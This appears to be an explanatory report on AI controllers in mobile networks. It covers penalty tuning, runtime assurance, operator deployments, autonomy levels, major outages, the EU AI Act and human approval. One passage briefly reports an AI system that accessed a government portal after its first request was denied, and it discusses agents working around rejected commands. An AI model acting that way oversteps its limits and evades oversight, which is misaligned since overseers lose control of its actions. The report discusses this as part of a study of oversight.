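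Their method, ATTUNE, keeps adjusting the penalty weight λ after training has ended. The energy saver receives λ as an input and learns in training to be more cautious when λ is higher. In operation, its neural network stays the same, and once per simulated hour the software updates

λ ← λ × e^(α × (measured share − target share) ÷ target share)

within a permitted range, where α is the step size. With α = 0.5, a target of 5 percent and a measured share of 7 percent, λ rises by a factor of e^0.2, or about 22 percent. If service is better than the target, λ falls.

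With this feedback, all 20 pairs came within half a percentage point of the target. Three still exceeded the 5 percent limit, by at most 0.07 percentage points, and lowering the target to 4.8 percent brought every pair within it.

The adjustment is a feedback loop too, so it can also become unstable. Close to the target, and ignoring noise, Ko and colleagues show that each update changes the remaining error in λ, on a logarithmic scale, to

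new error = (1 − αa) × old error

where a measures how strongly service responds to λ. If αa is 0.2, roughly the value in their tests, an error of 10 shrinks to 8 and then 6.4. If αa is 1.5, it goes to −5 and then 2.5, overshooting each time but still shrinking. If αa is 2.5, it goes to −15 and then 22.5, and the loop is unstable. A new partner can change a, so a step size that was safe with the old load balancer may not be safe with the new one.

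A small step size keeps the loop stable but slows it. After a change of partner, the pairs typically took 11 simulated hours to meet the researchers' test for tracking the target, and after a change in traffic they took 18 or 19. Each simulated hour represented a day of traffic, so Ko and colleagues estimate that adapting to new traffic could take about three weeks in a real network.

Feedback also can't make up for every mismatch. When the energy saver had trained with 75 users and the load balancer with 100, only 12 of 20 pairs came close to the target in a network with 100 users. With 125 users, the network exceeded the limit even with every cell on.

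The method treats the permitted share of poorly served users as a target to reach. With only 75 users, a fixed λ left less than 1.6 percent poorly served. ATTUNE let this share rise to 4.6 percent and increased the energy saving from 34.8 to 40.7 percent. An operator that regards 5 percent as a worst case rather than an acceptable normal level should set a lower target.

### Language models that negotiate

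Controllers could also agree on a setting before they change it. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (2026) simulates two slices, one with a delay limit of 50 milliseconds and the other with a limit of 10. A small language model represents each slice, and the two models negotiate for at most five rounds over how to divide 60 megahertz of radio bandwidth and a shared pool of computing power. *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025) uses a similar design, in which each model checks the other's offer against its own limits and may make a counter-offer.

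Negotiation avoids one cause of AURA's problem by giving each controller information about the other's goals, but it doesn't remove the delay between a change and its measured effect. In the 2026 simulation, each trial followed the agreed division for a tenth of a second (ten steps of 10 milliseconds), which is too short to show whether a series of agreements would settle down or swing back and forth. In xTRUCE, a fixed program chose the settings, so its tests do not show what happens when language models control a network directly.

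### Rechecking decisions when conditions change

AURA checks a change once, before approving it. If traffic then rises, the cap stays where it is until a controller proposes another change. Belter and Głąbowski propose treating approval as temporary. In their "dependency-aware runtime assurance", a decision consists of an action, the assumptions that make it acceptable, and the resources and other controllers it depends on. They write the condition for a decision d to be valid at time t as

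Valid(d, t) = the network's state at t satisfies the assumptions, and the dependencies at t are close enough to those recorded

In their example, an energy controller requests permission to switch off a carrier, one of a cell's frequency bands. It assumes that traffic will stay below a threshold, that the remaining capacity is sufficient and that no other controller needs the carrier. The assurance layer approves the action. Before the carrier is switched off, another controller predicts a rise in traffic, which invalidates the approval. The assurance layer then lowers the carrier's power instead of switching it off. It could also delay or reject the action, or switch the carrier back on if it were already off.

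This approach might have broken the deadlock in AURA's experiment. The arbiter would have recorded that a cap of 44 was acceptable only while the protected slice didn't need more capacity. When the delay controller requested a larger quota, this assumption would have failed, and the arbiter could have re-evaluated the cap instead of rejecting the request.

Learned controllers don't usually list their assumptions, so Belter and Głąbowski suggest four ways to obtain them:

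- take fixed limits from the operator's policies and service agreements
- record the state of the network when the controller made the decision
- use explanation methods to estimate which inputs mattered
- learn from experience in which conditions similar decisions worked

The second method is available for any controller, but it doesn't show which conditions matter. If the assumptions are incomplete, Belter and Głąbowski would initially treat a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. Traffic changes every second, so someone has to decide how much change is acceptable. Suppose a carrier was switched off at 20 percent load and can safely stay off up to 35 percent. A limit of 21 percent would cause constant rechecks, and with a limit of 50 percent the recheck would come after the load had passed the safe level.

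Rechecking can also create a new feedback loop. If the layer switches a carrier on when the traffic forecast rises above a threshold and approves switching it off when the forecast falls below it, a forecast that hovers around the threshold will make the carrier switch repeatedly. To prevent this, rechecks would need their own dwell time or separate thresholds for switching on and off, with a gap between them. Undoing one decision can also invalidate others that relied on it.

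The checks have to fit into the time available. Belter and Głąbowski require that

decision time + assurance time + enforcement time ≤ time allowed for the control loop

If an xApp has 100 milliseconds and needs 60 to decide and 30 to carry out the decision, only 10 remain for assurance. One proposal is for the assurance layer to make simple comparisons before the action and run the slower analysis of conflicts in the background. If time runs out, the layer rejects the less important action.

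The proposal has a notation for decisions, a condition for their validity and a set of possible responses. It does not define how closely the dependencies must match the recorded ones, and it includes no theorem showing that the network will settle. Belter and Głąbowski have not built the system, and they leave testing its speed and ability to handle many controllers to future experiments. In their survey, Wadud and colleagues found a related gap in existing research, where few studies check whether service recovered after an arbiter resolved a conflict.

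## How much authority do operators give AI controllers today, and what does the law require?

Operators have begun to let AI controllers change settings on commercial networks, but such deployments are still rare and mostly limited to narrow tasks. *Deploying agentic AI in live networks* (Pearce, 2026) introduces an industry panel on why an index of operators found so few systems in production that were genuinely "agentic", meaning that they plan and carry out several steps themselves. Most of the public information about these systems comes from operators and their suppliers, who choose which results to publish.

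### Deutsche Telekom and Orange

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian manages mobile capacity at large public events. Geelen (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, reports that it has been live in Germany since November 2025. It uses Google's Gemini language models, and Geelen's launch announcement describes three steps:

1. One agent searches online directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size and location.
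2. Another checks whether nearby antennas can handle the expected traffic, monitors the load during the event and recommends changes.
3. A third carries out the changes, for example by reallocating network resources or adjusting the configuration, and records each action and its outcome.

In its first month, RAN Guardian triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets. During the 2026 Carnival season, it checked 611 sites that served about 130 large events. Only five sites, less than 1 percent, reached peak load, and RAN Guardian adjusted those five. Changing so few sites limits the harm it could have done but also provides little evidence of how good its decisions are.

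Deutsche Telekom mainly reports time savings. According to the launch announcement, a typical process takes a few minutes instead of about an hour. According to the later announcement, managing a major event takes about a minute instead of hours. Neither announcement gives figures for dropped calls or throughput at the adjusted sites, or explains how RAN Guardian reverses a bad change.

The company is also developing a successor, MINDR, to cover the core network and the links between sites as well as the RAN. In February 2026, the company planned the first production releases for later that year. According to Deutsche Telekom (2026), several agents will check one another's explanations of a fault to reduce false alarms. But if the agents all use the same language model, they may make the same mistake.

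*Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that Deutsche Telekom wants increasingly autonomous networks but will keep human approval for critical changes. The effect of such a rule depends on which changes count as critical. Tilting one antenna by half a degree is clearly routine and changing how the core network routes traffic is clearly critical, but tilting 5,000 antennas by half a degree on the same night is harder to classify.

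Orange describes its approach as a series of stages. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet, the company's vice-president for cloud and software engineering, describes a progression from assisting people to recommending actions, then to acting within defined boundaries, and eventually to coordinating work across several parts of the network. For antenna tilt, the stages might look like this:

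| Stage | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Assist | Shows an engineer where coverage has fallen |
| Recommend | Proposes a new angle, which the engineer accepts or rejects |
| Act within boundaries | Changes the angle itself, by at most half a degree a day |
| Coordinate | Plans tilt together with changes elsewhere in the network |

Ensarguet wants operators to earn trust and prove business value at each stage instead of treating autonomy as the goal. But a good record at one stage can be misleading at the next. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 recommendations and an engineer rejects the 50 bad ones. Every change that reaches the network works well, but without the engineer, one in twenty would have been bad. The operator should therefore judge the controller on all its recommendations, including the rejected ones.

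### Live networks elsewhere

Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026) gives results for operators in the United States, China and Indonesia. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* covers a Danish operator, and Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) covers an Australian one.

| Operator | What the automation does | Reported result |
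|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile US | Adjusts antennas | About 30,000 changes during a winter storm in January 2026 |
| China Mobile | Helps to run its network operations centres | Over 30% less back-office maintenance labour; repairs about 30% faster |
| Telkomsel, Indonesia | Predicts network problems, in a regional trial | 12.6% less lost traffic; repairs 6% faster |
| TDC NET, Denmark | Reduces the energy that cells use | About 5% less energy per gigabyte; an estimated 800 megawatt-hours saved |
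| NBN Co, Australia | Corrects for weather that bends radio signals | Industry validation for this task |

T-Mobile's figure shows how much authority an operator may give to automation in an emergency. The storm cut power to more than a million electricity customers, and T-Mobile's chief technology officer, John Saw, said the changes were meant to keep as many people connected as possible. He gave the number of changes but didn't say how many helped. The figure also doesn't show whether a learned model or fixed rules chose the new settings.

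NBN Co, which serves homes over fixed wireless links, has the system with the clearest provision for reversing a change. An AI agent built by the equipment supplier Ericsson predicts when the weather will degrade the links, finds the cause, then generates and carries out a fix, with automatic rollback. People set the objective but take no part in the "standard operational flow", though they may be needed in cases outside it.

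TDC NET's controller, also from Ericsson, has run on the live network since May 2024. Energy per gigabyte is a convenient measure, but it also falls when traffic grows. If a cell carries 5.3 percent more data with the same energy, its energy per gigabyte drops by 5 percent even without a controller. Comparing the results with similar cells under the old rules would separate the controller's effect from that of traffic growth. The operator would also need to check that service had not suffered. China Mobile's results are even harder to attribute to a single controller, because they describe whole operations centres.

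These deployments nevertheless mark a change. Commenting on a 2024 industry document in *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint*, the German test laboratory EANTC described automated optimisation as still experimental in most parts of the network because mistakes could do harm. However, people still have a role. Telecoms Tech News reports that the research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed human reviewers from the handling of exceptions.

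### What an autonomy level measures

Operators often describe their progress using a scale from TM Forum, an alliance of telecoms operators and technology companies. The scale runs from Level 0, where people operate the network manually with some help from monitoring tools, to Level 5, full autonomy. As Telecoms Tech News explains, TM Forum scores who performs five tasks:

| Task | Level 4 | Level 5 |
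|---|---|---|
| Notice what is happening | Software | Software |
| Work out why | Software | Software |
| Decide what to do | Software | Software |
| Carry out the decision | Software | Software |
| Set the goal | People and software | Software |
| Where this applies | Selected scenarios | All scenarios |

A scenario combines one type of work with one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN. NBN Co's Level 4 validation covers a single service on its fixed wireless network. In Malaysia, Digital Nasional Berhad's validation covers only throughput management, according to TelecomDrive's *DNB, Ericsson secure TM Forum's validation of Level 4 Autonomy*. An operator can hold several validations while people still run most of its network.

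At first, operators assessed themselves. In 2025 TM Forum added a service that checks their assessments. Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress* (2025) describes it as an independent audit. Only evaluators who have completed TM Forum's training may submit an assessment. The audit is independent of the operator being assessed, but TM Forum's members include both operators and the suppliers whose products it validates. TDC NET received the first validation, and by June 2026 TM Forum had awarded 17 operators a total of 40 validations.

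Measurements of operators' automation levels are uncertain. Fierce Network reports that TM Forum found its own evaluation tool too subjective and high-level and is working on improvements. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21 percent put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19 percent a year earlier, a difference of two or three people in a survey of that size. A study by the consultancy Accenture placed 79 percent of operators at Level 0 or 1, whereas TM Forum places most between Levels 2 and 3. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the operators' alliance NGMN, also describes today's automation as Level 2 or 3.

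Even a perfectly measured autonomy level would show only how people and software divide the work, not how often the software is wrong. Suppose two antenna-tilt controllers both detect poor coverage, diagnose it, choose a new angle and apply it without help. One makes a harmful change once in 10,000 decisions and the other once in 100. Both perform the tasks that define Level 4, but the second is far more dangerous because nobody checks the decisions and it makes harmful ones more often. Validation for one scenario also can't rule out conflicts with other controllers.

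### TM Forum's work on trust

TM Forum has started to treat trust separately from autonomy. In *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success*, chief analyst Newman distinguishes governance, which sets rules and provides the means to monitor them, from assurance, which requires evidence that people and systems follow the rules in practice. The article previews a survey, conducted with IBM, of people who make decisions about AI at 130 operators. Seventy-two percent of respondents were confident that their AI was trustworthy, but only 14 percent could produce evidence that an outsider could review.

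The survey found that operators' deployment and governance of AI advanced roughly together, but that their evidence of compliance lagged behind their rules. Newman argues that periodic statements from company auditors will not work for autonomous systems, and that operators need to generate evidence continuously as the systems run. For a radio controller, that evidence is the decision logs described earlier. TM Forum also plans a set of "AI trust levels", which could give operators a measure that autonomy levels do not provide.

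In June, a TM Forum project demonstrated part of what this would involve. The demonstration verified each agent's identity, enforced policies while the agent was running and recorded evidence of its actions, according to TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent you cannot scale autonomy* (2026). These functions can show that an authorised agent stayed within its permissions, but not whether a permitted change to antenna tilt was good for users.

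In September, TM Forum urged operators to limit AI agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*, 2026). A week later, TM Forum followed with a benchmark for autonomous network agents, developed with Accenture, according to TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex* (2026). The partnership will also produce a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification. Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* describes it as a way to help companies adopt technologies such as agents that deal directly with each other.

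The certificate's name includes the word "governance", but by Newman's distinction, an operator could have excellent rules and still lack evidence that its controllers obey them. A certificate based only on procedures would not provide that evidence. Evaluators would also have to examine records from live controllers, including blocked actions and rollbacks.

Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy an operator can safely grant an agent if it can't prove what the agent did, why it did it or whether it stayed within its limits. He cites a case outside telecoms in which an AI system accessed an Australian government portal after its first request was denied. A telecoms agent that tried to work around a rejected command would be just as hard to supervise. The component that enforces a limit therefore has to be one the agent can't alter or bypass.

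### How far a bad change can spread

Faulty configuration changes caused two large outages. People, not AI, planned and made both changes. Both outages began in the core network, where one error can affect far more users than a badly tilted antenna can.

On 22 February 2024, the US operator AT&T added equipment with a configuration error to its network. Within three minutes, the network went into a protective mode and disconnected every device. That July, the US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), reported that the outage had affected more than 125 million devices, blocked more than 92 million voice calls and prevented more than 25,000 calls to the emergency number 911.

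The FCC found that AT&T had skipped the peer review its own procedures required, had not adequately tested the change in the laboratory or checked it after installation, and lacked network controls to contain the error. Engineers took nearly two hours to reverse the change, but service took at least 12 hours to recover fully because millions of phones tried to reconnect at once and overloaded the systems that register them.

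The Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile and fixed networks for about 26 hours in July 2022, affecting more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners, a consultancy, investigated for the Canadian regulator. In the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, Rogers staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers. The routers then received too much data and crashed. Engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause, partly because the network they used to manage the equipment depended on the core that had failed.

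Rogers had originally rated the whole upgrade as high risk. After the earlier phases went well, an algorithm that scored planned changes reduced the rating to low, so the change that caused the failure received less scrutiny than it needed. The earlier phases had involved different changes, so their success was poor evidence that deleting the filter was safe. The algorithm only rated requests and did not control the network, but an operator would make the same mistake with an AI controller if, after months of good tilt decisions, it gave the controller authority over a different kind of setting.

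The outage also bears on Deutsche Telekom's rule that humans must approve critical changes, which offers little protection if the process that classifies changes can label a critical one as routine. An operator could reduce this risk by classifying each change by the largest number of users it could affect, whatever its expected effect. The operator also needs a way to reach its equipment and stop a controller without relying on the network the controller is changing.

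None of the accounts of live AI controllers cited here mentions an outage that a controller caused. This is weak evidence of safety, since most of these accounts are announcements of successes. Officials would also rarely investigate small failures, such as a coverage hole that lasts one evening.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public mobile networks. Whether a radio controller is high-risk therefore depends on whether it counts as a safety component.

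The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger property or people's health and safety. An accompanying recital, which guides interpretation, is narrower. It describes components that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, and it excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

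A controller that tilts antennas to raise throughput has no safety function, so an operator could reasonably argue that the Act does not treat it as high-risk. The opposing argument is that a bad tilt can prevent an emergency call and so endanger someone's health. A learned monitor meant to protect emergency coverage would fit the definition more easily, so the Act could regulate the monitor more strictly than the controller it supervises.

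If a controller is high-risk, its provider must manage its risks, document how it works, design it to keep logs and show that it is accurate and robust. The provider is normally the supplier, but an operator that develops a controller and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider. An operator that uses someone else's high-risk controller must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

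For critical infrastructure, the Act lets providers assess their own compliance and does not require an outside audit. A controller that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that the original one described. If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report the disruption within two days of learning of it.

The Act as adopted applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Operators should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies.

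### Security and outage rules

Telecoms law applies to a failure whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI controller caused it. The main reporting duties at the end of 2025 were:

| Place | What operators must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the NIS2 directive | Significant incidents, including severe disruption of service | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report within a month |
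| UK, under the Communications Act | Security compromises with a significant effect on the network or service | As soon as reasonably practicable |
| US, under FCC rules | For mobile calls, outages of at least 30 minutes that could affect 900,000 user-minutes | Notice within 120 minutes, initial report within 72 hours, final report within 30 days |

The EU and UK rules also require operators to manage risks before anything fails. Under British law, a security compromise includes anything that reduces a network's availability, performance or functionality, even if no attacker is involved. A badly tested controller could therefore put an operator in breach of its duties.

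User-minutes are the number of affected users multiplied by the length of the outage. A 30-minute outage reaches the American threshold if it could affect 30,000 users. A coverage hole that affects 200 people for a day amounts to 288,000 user-minutes, less than a third of the threshold. Outage reports will therefore include a collapse like AT&T's but may miss a controller that regularly leaves a few streets without service.

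None of these rules specifically requires routine audits of radio controllers. EU regulators can order targeted security audits of large operators, and Britain's Ofcom can assess whether an operator meets its security duties. Either could examine a controller as part of a wider inquiry. The testing requirements in 3GPP and O-RAN specifications are industry standards, and an operator's contract with its supplier may be the most direct way to enforce them.

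### What should people approve?

When an engineer signs off a change, the operator knows who is responsible for judging it acceptable and what information they used. The engineer may also know something missing from the controller's data, such as a hospital opening next week or a crane blocking a signal. Approval is practical for slow decisions. If a controller proposes a few tilt changes a day, an engineer has time to look at each site.

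Having a person approve each decision stops being practical as decisions become faster or more numerous. An xApp that acts ten times a second makes 864,000 decisions a day. At one minute each, T-Mobile's 30,000 antenna changes would have taken 500 hours to approve, while people were losing their connections. Approval can become a formality long before that point. An engineer who has accepted 500 good proposals in a row may no longer read the next one carefully, though the log will still contain their signature.

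The AI Act does not demand approval of each decision. It requires that people can understand a high-risk system's limits, watch for problems, override its output and stop it. It also requires that they remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For a fast controller, people can do this only by making the important decisions in advance:

| Decision | Suitable human role |
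|---|---|
| Dividing PRBs every 100 milliseconds | Approve the limits and the fallback controller beforehand |
| Changing one antenna's tilt within an approved range | Review samples and every rollback |
| Installing a new version of a controller | Approve each version after testing |
| Widening a controller's limits or changing many cells at once | Approve each case, with a second reviewer |

Under this arrangement, the person who approves a limit is responsible for every action it permits. This is more responsibility than approving a single antenna tilt change, so that person needs to know the worst outcome the limit allows as well as the average result. The operator also has to give someone the authority to stop the controller at night and a tested way to do it, because an engineer who must first find a manager may act too late in an outage.
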